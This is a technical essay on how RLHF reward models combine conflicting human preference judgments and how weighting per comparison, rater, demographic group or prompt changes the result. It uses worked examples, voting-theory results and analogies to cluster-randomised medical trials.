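# Equal weight per comparison, rater, group or prompt when AI systems learn from human preferences

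## How a reward model turns many people's choices into one score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is a way of training AI assistants on people's judgments of their responses. Most people can tell which of two answers they like better, even though nobody can fully specify what makes an answer good. So a developer shows people a request with two responses and records which one they pick. The developer uses thousands of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score any response, and then trains the assistant to produce responses that score highly.

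The people making the choices often disagree, but the reward model gives each response only one score. How training combines conflicting choices into that score depends on whether it gives equal weight to each recorded choice, each person, each demographic group or each request.

RLHF is now one of several stages of training. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists it alongside imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. According to Lambert, RLHF mostly shapes style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, which people also differ on. AI models now make many of the judgments that people used to make, but the leading labs still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

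### From one choice to the assistant's behaviour

In one of Lambert's examples, a user writes that they have to give a presentation tomorrow and are panicking. This message is the prompt. A blunt response tells the user to practise, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. A warm response acknowledges the stress and suggests one quick run-through before resting. A rater (papers also say annotator, labeler or crowdworker) reads both and picks the warm one. The prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response together form a single comparison, also called a label.

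*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes this process for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and asked them to rank between four and nine responses to a prompt. A ranking of four responses gives 6 pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine gives 36.

The reward model is usually a language model with a small addition that makes it output a number. To connect those numbers with people's choices, developers use the Bradley–Terry model. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The chance that a rater prefers $y$ to $y'$ is then

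$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being chosen. A response that scores one point higher than the other has a 73 percent chance, and one that scores three points higher has a 95 percent chance. These chances depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change them.

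Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. If comparison $n$ has preferred response $y_n^+$ and rejected response $y_n^-$, the quantity to minimise is the logistic loss

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \log\Big(1 + e^{-\left(r(x_n,\,y_n^+) - r(x_n,\,y_n^-)\right)}\Big).$$

Each comparison adds a penalty of 0.69 if the two scores are equal, 0.31 if the preferred response leads by a point, and 1.31 if it trails by a point. Suppose ten raters compare the warm and blunt responses, and seven choose the warm one. If the model can set these two scores freely, the total penalty is smallest when the predicted chance of a rater choosing the warm response is 0.7, which means that response leads by $\log(7/3)$, or about 0.85 points.

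In the last step, the assistant writes responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty limits how far the assistant drifts from the model it started as. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the ideal outcome of this step, in which a response's new probability is proportional to its old probability times $e^{\beta r}$. Here $r$ is the response's score, and a larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty.

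This step can magnify a modest majority. If an assistant was equally likely to write the warm or the blunt response beforehand, then with $\beta = 1$ the lead of 0.85 points makes the warm response 7/3 times as likely as the blunt one, which matches the raters' split. With $\beta = 5$, the warm response becomes 69 times as likely, so the assistant writes it rather than the blunt one about 99 percent of the time, even though three raters in ten preferred the blunt one. If slightly more than half the raters had preferred bluntness, the same step would have favoured the blunt response, so it matters a lot how the balance of preferences is computed.

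Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization, which trains the assistant itself with a loss of the same form. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) show that the two methods are equivalent in their theoretical setting, so dropping the reward model doesn't remove the problem.

### A plain sum already fixes the weights

The loss above has no visible weights, but it is a special case of a loss that does:

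$$\mathcal{L}_w(r) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n \log\Big(1 + e^{-\left(r(x_n,\,y_n^+) - r(x_n,\,y_n^-)\right)}\Big).$$

The plain sum sets every $w_n$ to 1, so a rater who supplied 400 comparisons has a hundred times the total weight of a rater who supplied 4. In the two-response case, the fitted chance of preferring the warm response equals the fraction of total weight on comparisons that favour it. Equal weights give the 7 in 10 from before, but other weights could give 4 in 10 from the same ten choices.

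Lambert's sample code averages over the comparisons in a batch, which has the same effect as summing them when the batches are of equal size. Ouyang and colleagues divide by the number of pairs in each ranking, so a ranking of nine responses doesn't count six times as much as a ranking of four. They did this mainly to stop the reward model from overfitting and to save computation, but it also changed the weights. Every version of the loss sets weights, because leaving them out is the same as setting them all to 1.

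### Correcting errors and settling disagreements

Whether the weights matter much depends on why raters disagree. In 1929, Ernst Zermelo used the mathematics behind the Bradley–Terry model to rank players from tournament results. Each game is noisy evidence of a player's strength, and more games give a better estimate. RLHF inherited this way of interpreting comparisons. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that the standard methods assume a true reward function, which people's choices reflect with some noise.

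Sometimes that's a fair description. If two responses give different boiling points for ethanol, one is closer to the truth, and raters who pick the other have made a mistake. When all raters' choices follow the same underlying scores with the same amount of noise, any positive weights that don't depend on the choices lead to the same scores once there is enough data. Equal weight per comparison gets there with the fewest comparisons.

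Even for factual questions, there is no special reason to weight raters equally. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes both the standard model, which treats all annotators as identical, and variants that estimate a reliability $\gamma_u$ for each rater $u$ and multiply the score difference by it. A rater with a $\gamma_u$ near zero chooses almost at random, and the fit gives that rater's choices little influence, which is desirable when the only goal is a correct answer, such as the right boiling point.

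With the warm and blunt responses, raters disagree because they want different things. A rater who prefers bluntness hasn't made a mistake, and more data wouldn't change that preference. Since no common set of scores underlies the raters' choices, the fitted score is a compromise between them, and the weights determine how much each preference counts. In this case the loss works as a voting rule, even though its formula hasn't changed.

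It's often impossible to tell from the comparisons whether raters disagree because they make mistakes or because they have different preferences. Ouyang and colleagues found that their raters agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time. That figure would arise if every rater had the same 84 percent chance of picking the better response in each pair, or if 84 percent of raters firmly preferred one response in each pair and 16 percent firmly preferred the other. Asking the same people again would help to separate the two explanations, but a dataset with one answer per person per pair lacks that evidence. Most real datasets probably contain both mistakes and different preferences. For example, a rater comparing two medical answers can misjudge a dosage and also prefer short answers. Lambert still lists as an open question whether developers treat disagreement as noise or as a signal.

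Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, write that a reward model has to solve two problems. It must generalise from the responses that raters saw to new ones, and it must aggregate the preferences of raters who disagree. Dai and Fleisig argue that research had focused almost entirely on generalisation, which is reasonable only if raters don't disagree meaningfully.

### The voting rule inside the loss

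In an idealised case, the loss implements exactly the Borda count, a voting rule named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. The fitted scores rank the responses to a prompt by their Borda scores, where a response's Borda score is the average chance that a rater prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. This holds when comparisons are unlimited, their pairs come from independent random draws of candidate responses, and the model can give each response any score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved this for RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning*, and the underlying equation goes back to Zermelo.

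During training, each comparison a response wins pushes its score up, and each one it loses pushes its score down. The push is stronger when the model had predicted the opposite result. The score stops moving when the response's average predicted chance of winning equals its average actual win rate. Because all the responses face the same pool of alternatives, a higher score always means a higher average predicted chance of winning. The response with the higher actual win rate therefore ends up with the higher score.

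A response that wins a majority vote against every alternative can still have a lower average score than one of them. Suppose we add a third response to the panicking presenter, one that is short but kind, and ask 100 raters about every pair. Fifty-five rank the blunt response first, the short-but-kind one second and the warm one last. The other 45 rank the short-but-kind response first, the warm one second and the blunt one last. The blunt response beats each rival by 55 to 45, so its Borda score is 0.55. The short-but-kind response loses to the blunt one but beats the warm one unanimously, so its Borda score is the average of 0.45 and 1, or 0.725, and the reward model ranks it first.

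*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) counts this among the known failures of Borda's rule, which can pass over an option that beats every other option head-to-head. Halpern and colleagues also note that the rule favours responses that nearly everyone finds acceptable over responses that a narrow majority loves and the rest dislike. That seems desirable in a product for many people, though critics reply that it rewards blandness. Developers can get a different rule by changing the loss, since the choice of loss determines the rule, as *Differential Voting* (2026) sets out. Halpern and colleagues report that it is common to replace each split with its majority verdict before training, which would put the blunt response first in this example.

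Borda scores also don't reflect how strongly people hold their preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly from high-income families. These customers would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, while the low-income minority badly needs the information. Because each comparison records only which answer a person prefers, answers that mention the grant score lower and the chatbot learns to mention it less. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no deterministic method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such comparisons, however many there are.

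The theorem describes a real reward model only approximately. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) explains that when raters have compared only some of the pairs, the Borda ranking becomes ambiguous and can differ from the Bradley–Terry ranking. Near-copies of a response among the candidates can also shift the scores. A real reward model scores all responses with one shared set of parameters, so fitting some comparisons can worsen the fit to others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple linear reward model can rank two responses in the opposite order from the one every rater prefers. The Borda result is best read as a description of the loss function's target.

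### Whose average it is

The definition of the Borda score uses the chance that "a rater" prefers one response to another. In their theory, Halpern and colleagues define this as the chance for a person drawn at random from the target population, the people whose preferences the data are meant to represent. Training with a plain sum instead uses the share of comparisons in the dataset that favour the response, so people who supplied more comparisons have more influence.

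Gölz and colleagues describe the reward model as fitting the utility of a "mythical" representative user. The weights determine who this user resembles. For ease of exposition, they assume that each user supplies the same number of comparisons, so drawing a comparison at random is equivalent to drawing a user at random. Real data collection doesn't ensure equal numbers. Dai and Fleisig stress that raters see only small subsets of the responses, with no guarantee about who judges what, whereas voters in an election all rank the same candidates.

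In the example with 100 raters, suppose the 55 who put the blunt response first each supply twice as many comparisons on every pair as each of the other 45. Their share of the weight then rises from 55 to 71 percent.

| Response | Borda score, all raters equally active | Borda score, the 55 twice as active |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Short but kind | 0.725 | 0.645 |
| Warm | 0.225 | 0.145 |

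The top response switches from the short-but-kind one to the blunt one when the share of the weight rises above two-thirds, even though nobody has changed their mind.

### Anonymity

In social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, a condition called anonymity seems to forbid giving some people more weight than others. It requires that swapping two people's preferences never changes the outcome. *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* (2025) writes it as $f(R) = f(\pi(R))$, where $R$ lists every voter's preferences, $f$ is the voting rule and $\pi$ is any reshuffling of the voters. The outcome may depend on how many people hold each view, but not on which people hold it.

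Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, apply the condition to AI systems but doubt that it is the right requirement. It rules out giving different weights to different people, yet an AI system may affect some people far more than others, and those people may deserve more say. It is also too easy to satisfy, because a system that ignores everybody treats everybody equally. The condition is still useful as a test, because applying it requires a developer to specify whose preferences should be interchangeable.

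An election meets the condition by giving each voter one ballot and counting all ballots equally. A plain sum over comparisons doesn't depend on raters' names either, and in that sense Siththaranjan and colleagues can write that RLHF combines annotators' data "anonymously". But the sum treats comparisons as interchangeable, and it treats raters that way only if they all judge the same pairs equally often. In the example of 100 raters with the 55 twice as active, suppose seven of the busy raters swap preferences with seven of the less active ones. The split is still 55 to 45, but the blunt-first side's share of the weight drops from 71 percent to just under two-thirds, and the short-but-kind response wins.

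## Four definitions of equal weight and an example where they disagree

A developer who wants each rater, demographic group or prompt to count equally, rather than each comparison, has to change the weights $w_n$ in the loss. The formula for the weights is different in each of these three cases.

### The four formulas

Write $\ell_n$ for the logistic penalty that comparison $n$ adds to the loss. Let $i$ be the rater who made the comparison, $g$ that rater's group and $x$ the prompt. Rater $i$ supplied $N_i$ comparisons in total, group $g$ has $R_g$ raters, there are $G$ groups, and prompt $x$ has $M_x$ comparisons. Each rater belongs to exactly one group. The four losses are

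$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{comparison}} = \sum_n \ell_n, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{rater}} = \sum_n \frac{1}{N_i}\,\ell_n,$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{group}} = \sum_n \frac{1}{G\,R_g\,N_i}\,\ell_n, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{prompt}} = \sum_n \frac{1}{M_x}\,\ell_n.$$

Multiplying all the weights by the same number doesn't change which scores minimise the loss, so only the ratios between weights matter. The factor $G$, for instance, is the same for every comparison and only makes the weights add up to 1.

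Each formula also corresponds to a way of drawing training examples at random, which is often easier to think about.

| Unit of equal weight | Weight on a comparison | Equivalent random draw |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | $1$ | Draw any comparison |
| Rater | $1/N_i$ | Draw a rater, then one of that rater's comparisons |
| Group | $1/(G R_g N_i)$ | Draw a group, then a rater in it, then one of that rater's comparisons |
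| Prompt | $1/M_x$ | Draw a prompt, then one of the comparisons on it |

If we pick one of $R$ raters at random and then one of that rater's $N_i$ comparisons, the chance of drawing a particular comparison is $1/R \times 1/N_i$, which is proportional to the weight in the formula. Statisticians use the same equivalence for clustered data, such as several measurements from each patient. *Inference on the marginal distribution of clustered data with informative cluster size* (2018) describes a method that draws one observation at random from each cluster, analyses the sample and averages the results over many samples. This amounts to weighting each observation by the inverse of its cluster's size. *Methods for Observed-Cluster Inference When Cluster Size Is Informative* distinguishes the "typical" members that such a draw produces from the population of all members, in which large clusters dominate.

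*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) divides each rater's total penalty by that rater's number of comparisons, and describes the effect as "one person, one voice". The paper applies the weights within each training batch and divides by the batch's total weight, which keeps the training steps at a stable size. The batches have to be reasonably large for this to work, because in a batch of one comparison the weight cancels out.

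A developer could also give groups equal weight by drawing a group and then drawing any comparison from it, without first drawing a rater. Raters who made more comparisons would then have more weight within their group. The group formula above includes the step of drawing a rater, so raters within a group count equally too.

### Ten raters and two possible winners

Suppose ten raters compare direct responses, which answer the user's question outright, with cautious ones, which add warnings and caveats. Four raters always prefer the direct response and six always prefer the cautious one. All ten judge one pair on each of prompts 1 to 10. The four who prefer directness also judge 20 pairs each on prompt 11. A single ranking of five direct and four cautious responses produces 20 such comparisons.

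The raters belong to two groups. Group 1 has eight raters, including all six who prefer caution and two of the four who prefer directness. Group 2 has the other two.

The direct response wins 40 of the 100 comparisons on the first ten prompts and all 80 on prompt 11, for a total of 120 out of 180, or 66.7 percent. But only 40 percent of the raters prefer it. Its support is 25 percent in group 1 and 100 percent in group 2, which averages to 62.5 percent per group. It gets 40 percent on the first ten prompts and 100 percent on the eleventh, which averages to 45.5 percent per prompt. So the direct response wins if comparisons or groups count equally, and the cautious response wins if raters or prompts do.

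To turn these weighted shares into scores, suppose the reward model learns a single value for directness, so the score gap between the direct and cautious responses is the same on every prompt. As with the warm and blunt responses, if a share $s$ of the total weight favors the direct response, the gap is $\ln(s/(1-s))$, and reinforcement learning at strength $\beta$ multiplies the odds of the direct response by $e^{\beta \times \text{gap}}$. The table uses $\beta = 5$ and assumes the assistant was equally likely to write either response before reinforcement learning.

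| Unit of equal weight | Direct's share | Score gap | Odds multiplied by | Chance of a direct response after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 66.7% | 0.69 | 32 | 97% |
| Rater | 40.0% | −0.41 | 0.13 | 12% |
| Group | 62.5% | 0.51 | 12.9 | 93% |
| Prompt | 45.5% | −0.18 | 0.40 | 29% |

The same 180 judgments can therefore produce an assistant that is almost always direct or one that is usually cautious. A strength of 5 isn't extreme. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) derives a matching formula for two outcomes, in which training raises the population's preference for each outcome to a power, and finds that this power can be 10 or even 100. With equal weight per prompt, a power of 10 would reduce the direct response's share from 45.5 percent to 14 percent, and a power of 100 would reduce it to almost zero.

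These results depend on the assumption of a single shared gap. If the reward model could score each prompt independently, equal weight per prompt would have no effect, because it gives all comparisons on the same prompt the same weight and so leaves the split within each prompt unchanged. Equal weight per rater would still have an effect. Each comparison from the four busy raters has a weight of 1/30, against 1/10 for the others. On each of the first ten prompts, the direct response would get only 18 percent of the weight, even though four raters in ten prefer it, because two-thirds of those four raters' weight is on prompt 11. Real reward models fall between a single shared gap and fully independent scores, since what a model learns from one prompt partly carries over to others.

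### Changing one thing at a time

Small changes to the example move some of the shares and leave others alone, although nobody's preference changes.

| Version of the example | Per comparison | Per rater | Per group | Per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.7% | 40% | 62.5% | 45.5% |
| Extra 80 comparisons spread over ten new prompts | 66.7% | 40% | 62.5% | 70% |
| Extra 80 comparisons spread over prompts 1 to 10 | 66.7% | 40% | 62.5% | 66.7% |
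| Groups redrawn as two fives, each with two direct raters | 66.7% | 40% | 40% | 45.5% |
| No extra comparisons | 40% | 40% | 62.5% | 40% |

Suppose the four busy raters make their extra comparisons on ten new prompts, eight on each, instead of all on prompt 11. Half of the twenty prompts now have judgments only from people who prefer directness, and the share per prompt rises from 45.5 to 70 percent. This changes the winner per prompt, although the only difference is that the same number of judgments is spread over more prompts.

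Redrawing the groups similarly changes which response wins when each group has equal weight. A developer could do this just by sorting raters by age band instead of by country. If each group of five has two raters who prefer the direct response, support for that response is 40 percent in both groups and on average.

The share per rater stays at 40 percent throughout, but only because each rater always gives the same answer. Suppose the four busy raters preferred caution on prompt 11 and directness everywhere else. Each would have chosen the direct response in 10 of 30 comparisons, and the share per rater would be 13 percent. If they had never seen prompt 11, the share would be 40 percent. Equal weight per rater stops busy raters from having more influence, but the result still depends on which prompts each rater judged.

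### What a reversal requires

The gap between the plain sum and equal weight per unit has a simple formula. Take any kind of unit, such as raters, and let unit $u$ have $n_u$ comparisons, of which a share $s_u$ favours the direct response. Write $\bar n$ and $\bar s$ for the plain averages of these numbers across units. Equal weight per unit gives $\bar s$. Equal weight per comparison gives the pooled share, which is the average of $n_u s_u$ divided by $\bar n$. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, so the average of $n_u s_u$ equals $\bar n \bar s + \mathrm{Cov}(n,s)$. Dividing by $\bar n$ gives

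$$\text{pooled share} = \bar s + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(n, s)}{\bar n}.$$

In the example, four raters have 30 comparisons each and a share of 1, and six have 10 each and a share of 0. The average number of comparisons is 18 and the average share is 0.40. The average of $n_u s_u$ is 12, so the covariance is $12 - 18 \times 0.40 = 4.8$. The pooled share is $0.40 + 4.8/18 = 0.667$, as before. The same calculation for prompts gives $0.455 + 0.212 = 0.667$.

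The same formula applies to groups, with groups in place of raters and raters in place of comparisons. Group 1 has 8 raters and a share of 0.25, and group 2 has 2 raters and a share of 1. The larger group favors directness less, so the covariance term is negative, and the share per rater is $0.625 - 0.225 = 0.40$. Going from equal weight per group to equal weight per comparison therefore subtracts 0.225 because the groups are unequal in size and adds 0.267 because the raters are unequally active. These corrections nearly cancel, so it's a coincidence that the shares per group (0.625) and per comparison (0.667) are similar.

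Equal weight per unit and equal weight per comparison pick different winners when the covariance term favours the side that loses per unit and is larger than the winning side's margin over 50 percent. Caution's margin per rater is 10 percentage points, while the covariance term moves the share by almost 27 points towards directness. A much smaller shift would also reverse the result. If the other six raters supply 10 comparisons each, the direct response wins per comparison once the four who like it supply more than 15 each.

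The formula can also rule out a reversal without information about which raters prefer what. The covariance term equals the correlation between $n_u$ and $s_u$, times the standard deviation of the shares, times the standard deviation of the counts divided by their average. A correlation can't exceed 1, and with an average share of 0.40, the standard deviation of the shares can't exceed 0.49. So if the standard deviation of the counts is less than a fifth of their average, the term is below 0.10, which is too small to reverse a 60–40 split between raters. In the example, the standard deviation of the counts is 54 percent of their average, and the correlation is 1, which is the worst case.

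The covariance term is also part of the Price equation in evolutionary biology. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives it as the change in a population's average trait that results when some individuals leave more descendants than others. Here the trait is a preference for directness, and the number of comparisons replaces the number of descendants. Frank agrees with critics who call the equation a tautology that it is true of any data, but argues that rewriting a quantity this way can make relations easier to see. That seems right for preference data too, since the formula shows that we need to measure whether busy raters differ from the rest.

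Equal weight per pair and equal weight per annotator sometimes give nearly the same result. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) calculates averages for several categories of preference data both ways, and the results differ by less than one point per category. Since the covariance formula holds for averages of any quantity, the covariance term in those data must be equally small, and a developer could use either weighting with little effect on the averages. The difference may be larger in a dataset where a few people supply most of the comparisons.

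### When the definitions agree

If every rater judges every prompt equally often, $N_i$ is the same for all raters and $M_x$ is the same for all prompts. The weights $1/N_i$ and $1/M_x$ are then constants, so the losses per comparison, per rater and per prompt differ only by a constant factor. The same parameters minimize all three losses for any reward model, including one that scores each prompt independently.

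The loss per group can still differ, because its weights also depend on the number of raters in each group. Without the extra comparisons on prompt 11, the example is balanced in this sense, but the share per group is 62.5 percent and the other three shares are 40 percent. To make all four definitions agree for every reward model, a developer also needs the same number of raters in each group.

The weighted shares per comparison and per rater are also equal under a weaker condition, that busy raters have the same preferences on average as less active ones. The covariance is then zero, however uneven the counts are. But the weights in the two losses still differ, so a reward model that scores prompts separately can learn different scores for some prompts depending on which loss is used.

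A developer can plan for equal counts when hiring raters for a fixed task. This is much harder with feedback from users, who decide what to ask and how often to respond.

### The same choice in medical trials

Medical statisticians face a similar choice in cluster-randomised trials, which assign whole hospitals, schools or villages, rather than individual people, to a treatment. Researchers can average the treatment's effect over participants or over clusters, and the choice can matter because clusters usually differ in size. A participant corresponds to a comparison in preference data, and a cluster corresponds to a rater.

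Kahan, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials*, illustrate the difference with three clusters of 10 participants and three clusters of 100. The treatment has an effect of 5 in the small clusters and 1 in the large ones, so the average effect is 1.4 per participant and 3 per cluster. Both figures are correct, but the first describes the effect on the average participant and the second describes the effect on the average cluster. For a hospital programme that aims to reduce deaths, Kahan and colleagues recommend the average per participant because it reflects the effect on the whole population of patients. In a trial that aims to reduce unnecessary antibiotic prescriptions, with each doctor's patients as a cluster, the average per cluster may also be of interest because it describes the effect on doctors' habits.

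The two averages can have opposite signs. *Inference for Cluster Randomized Experiments with Non-ignorable Cluster Sizes* (Bugni, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which half the schools in a state have 40 students and half have 10. A programme has an effect of +1 on each student in the big schools and −2 on each student in the small ones. The average effect is −0.5 per school and +0.4 per student, so a policy maker would reject the programme based on the first average and adopt it based on the second. The covariance formula accounts for the difference. The covariance of size and effect is 22.5 and the average size is 25, so $-0.5 + 22.5/25 = 0.4$.

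Bugni and colleagues then suppose that the researchers test only 10 students in each big school and 5 in each small one. A plain average over the tested students is zero, which matches neither the average effect per school nor the average effect per student. With other sample sizes, it could fall anywhere between −1.72 and 0.93. This is probably the most useful part of the comparison for preference data, because the number of comparisons from each rater often depends on working hours or on how many responses each ranking contained. The plain sum then estimates an average over a population that nobody chose. Trial researchers make this mistake too. Bugni and colleagues found that as many as a third of the cluster-randomised experiments published in one economics journal from 2018 to 2022 used an analysis that doesn't necessarily estimate either average.

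Cluster crossover trials are even closer in structure to preference data. In a trial across hospitals, each hospital uses one treatment in one period and the alternative in another, so every patient belongs to both a hospital and a period, much as every comparison belongs to both a rater and a prompt. Lee, Forbes and colleagues (2025), in *What is estimated in cluster randomized crossover trials with informative sizes?*, define four averages for such a trial. The averages differ only in whether they give equal weight to each patient, each hospital, each period or each combination of hospital and period.

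The last of these suggests another option for preference data, equal weight for each combination of rater and prompt. The ten-rater example has 104 such combinations, and the direct response wins 44 of them, or 42.3 percent. Under this option, raters still gain influence by judging more prompts, but not by judging more pairs on the same prompt.

A standard statistical method can also set the weights without anyone choosing them. *Demystifying estimands in cluster-randomised trials* (Kahan, Blette and colleagues, 2023) explains that the linear mixed-effects model, commonly used for clustered data, gives a cluster of $n$ participants a weight proportional to $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$. Here $\rho$ is the correlation between outcomes in the same cluster, which the model estimates from the data. If $\rho$ is 0, participants count equally, and if $\rho$ is 1, clusters do. In between, the weights are a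 compromise that makes the estimate more precise, but it is hard to say what the result is an average over. Kahan and colleagues object that the data then determine which average is estimated, as well as its value.

They also show how much the choice can matter in a real trial, which compared a sedation protocol with usual care for 2,449 critically ill children on ventilators. The outcome was noisy breathing from a narrowed airway after doctors removed the breathing tube. When the effect was averaged over participants, the protocol multiplied the odds of this complication by 1.65, which was statistically significant. When it was averaged over the 31 clusters, the factor was 1.38, which wasn't significant. But the evidence that the effect varied with cluster size was weak (p = 0.21), so the two estimates could differ by chance. Likewise, when two units of weighting give different shares in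 a preference dataset with few raters, the shares might well agree in a larger dataset.

In response, Kahan, Bretz and colleagues (2026) ask trial researchers to specify how they weight individuals and clusters when they define the effect they want to estimate. Their *CRT-Estimands Framework*, developed through a survey of 73 participants and a meeting of experts, leaves the weighting open because the right choice depends on the trial's purpose.

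### Averages and majorities

All the reversals in the ten-rater example come from unequal counts of comparisons or of raters in a group. Taking a majority vote within each unit and then combining the verdicts can also reverse the result, even when all the counts are equal.

District elections are the familiar case. In an example from *Representation in District-Based Elections* (2026), a party has 80 percent support in one district, slightly over half in the second, slightly under half in the third and 10 percent in the last. It wins two of the four seats. If a little of its support moves from the weakest district to the third, it wins three seats, although its overall support is still 47.5 percent.

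The same arithmetic applies to prompts. Suppose 100 raters each compare a direct and a cautious response to each of four prompts, and the direct response gets 80, 51, 51 and 8 votes. Because every rater judges every prompt once, the direct response's share is 47.5 percent whether comparisons, raters or prompts get equal weight, and the cautious response wins narrowly. If the developer replaces the 100 judgments on each prompt with a single majority label, the direct response wins three of the four labels. With one score gap shared across the prompts, the direct response's score minus the cautious response's rises from −0.10 to 1.10.

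The covariance term is zero in this example, so unequal counts can't be the cause. A majority vote rounds each share to 0 or 1, so 51 votes have the same effect as 100, and 8 votes have the same effect as none. The direct response has two very narrow wins and one heavy defeat. Rounding turns the narrow wins into complete ones, while the heavy defeat counts no more than a narrow one would.

Majority labels move the result the other way in the ten-rater example. The cautious response wins ten of the eleven prompts, so the direct response's share per prompt drops from 45.5 to 9 percent. Majority votes produce a tie between the two groups, whereas averaging gave the direct response 62.5 percent. Majorities within demographic groups or separate majorities on each issue can also reverse the overall result.

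Training on majority labels produces what Halpern and colleagues identify as the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head majority contests they win. This rule isn't necessarily worse than averaging, but adopting it is a separate decision from choosing the unit, and one that is harder to undo. A developer who has kept every comparison, with its rater and prompt, can switch between the four weightings at any time. If only the majority labels remain, reweighting can't recover the size of each majority.

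## Equal weight per comparison

Equal weight per comparison is the default because the training data usually don't show who made each choice. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a typical preference dataset as a list of comparisons with no record of the rater. A developer shuffles this list, splits it into batches and adds one term to the loss for each comparison. Theorists often assume the same setup. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025), for example, the training algorithm receives the pooled comparisons but no information about the annotators.

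In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) explicitly chose this weighting for an early Anthropic assistant. Raters could indicate how strongly they preferred a response, but the researchers dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and treated the rest as "binary and of equal weight". A conversation typically produced about four comparisons, so raters who had longer conversations also gained influence.

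When several raters judge the same pair, a developer can merge their answers into one label or keep them all. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) tests both options and describes the second as "treating each annotator label as its own training instance". Keeping every answer gives each comparison equal weight, so a rater's influence is proportional to how many comparisons they judge.

### How unevenly people have contributed

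In several early datasets, a few people supplied most of the comparisons. Bai and colleagues report that roughly 20 crowdworkers supplied about 80 percent of their data when they were choosing whom to keep working with. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) lists 169,352 comparisons from 115 raters for the public version of these data. If both figures describe the same workforce, the 20 had, on average, 19 times as much weight per person as the other 95.

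The true number of raters may be higher, because 115 is also how many of the 324 workers in a related Anthropic project answered a demographic survey. In that project, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), workers tried to make a model say harmful things, and Anthropic used some of their comparisons to train its harmlessness model. About 50 of the roughly 300 workers made 80 percent of the attempts. For OpenAI's *WebGPT* (2021), a model that answered questions by browsing the web, five of the 56 contractors provided around half of the data, which included example answers as well as comparisons.

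OpenAssistant was a volunteer project to build an open dataset. Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) report in *OpenAssistant Conversations* that more than 13,500 volunteers completed over 625,000 tasks, an average of about 46 each. But their chart of contributions shows that a small number of "power users" supplied a significant part of the dataset. The project used a voting rule to combine volunteers' rankings of the same replies, so a power user had only one vote on each set of replies. Power users could still vote on more sets and write more of the replies that others ranked.

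Newer research datasets seem much more even. Community Alignment, which Zhang and colleagues collected at Meta, has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 raters in five countries. The median rater completed 26 conversations and 67 comparisons, and the mean is 65. PRISM, an earlier dataset with 1,500 raters, has a median of 19 and a mean of 18. When a few people supply most of the data, the mean is usually far above the median, and neither dataset shows this. In Anthropic's data, the mean would be about 1,470 comparisons per rater, while the 95 less active raters would average about 360.

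These datasets may not resemble commercial ones. The leading labs publish little about who supplies their current preference data, and the 2025 disclosures from OpenAI and Meta describe feedback from users rather than hired raters.

### Do busy raters prefer different responses?

As the covariance formula shows, unequal contributions change the result only if the busy raters in the dataset prefer different responses from the others. Suppose a share $a$ of the raters supplies a share $c$ of the comparisons. If a fraction $p$ of the busy raters' choices and a fraction $q$ of the others' choices favour the direct response, the formula becomes

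$$\text{share per comparison} - \text{share per rater} = (c - a)(p - q).$$

In Anthropic's data, $c$ is 0.80 and $a$ is 20/115, or 0.17, so a 10-point difference in preference between the two groups would move the result by 6.3 points.

| Data | Most active raters | Their share of the data | Effect of a 10-point difference in preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | 20 of 115 | 80% | 6.3 points |
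| *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* | 50 of 300 | 80% | 6.3 points |
| *WebGPT* | 5 of 56 | 50% | 4.1 points |

The two groups can also differ by chance. Suppose half of all people firmly prefer the direct response, half firmly prefer the cautious one, and busy people are no more likely than others to prefer either. Five people drawn at random will often split four to one. With WebGPT's numbers, the gap between the share per comparison and the share per rater would have a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, and with Anthropic's, about 8. So if a few people dominate a dataset, chance alone can reverse the result on a closely contested question.

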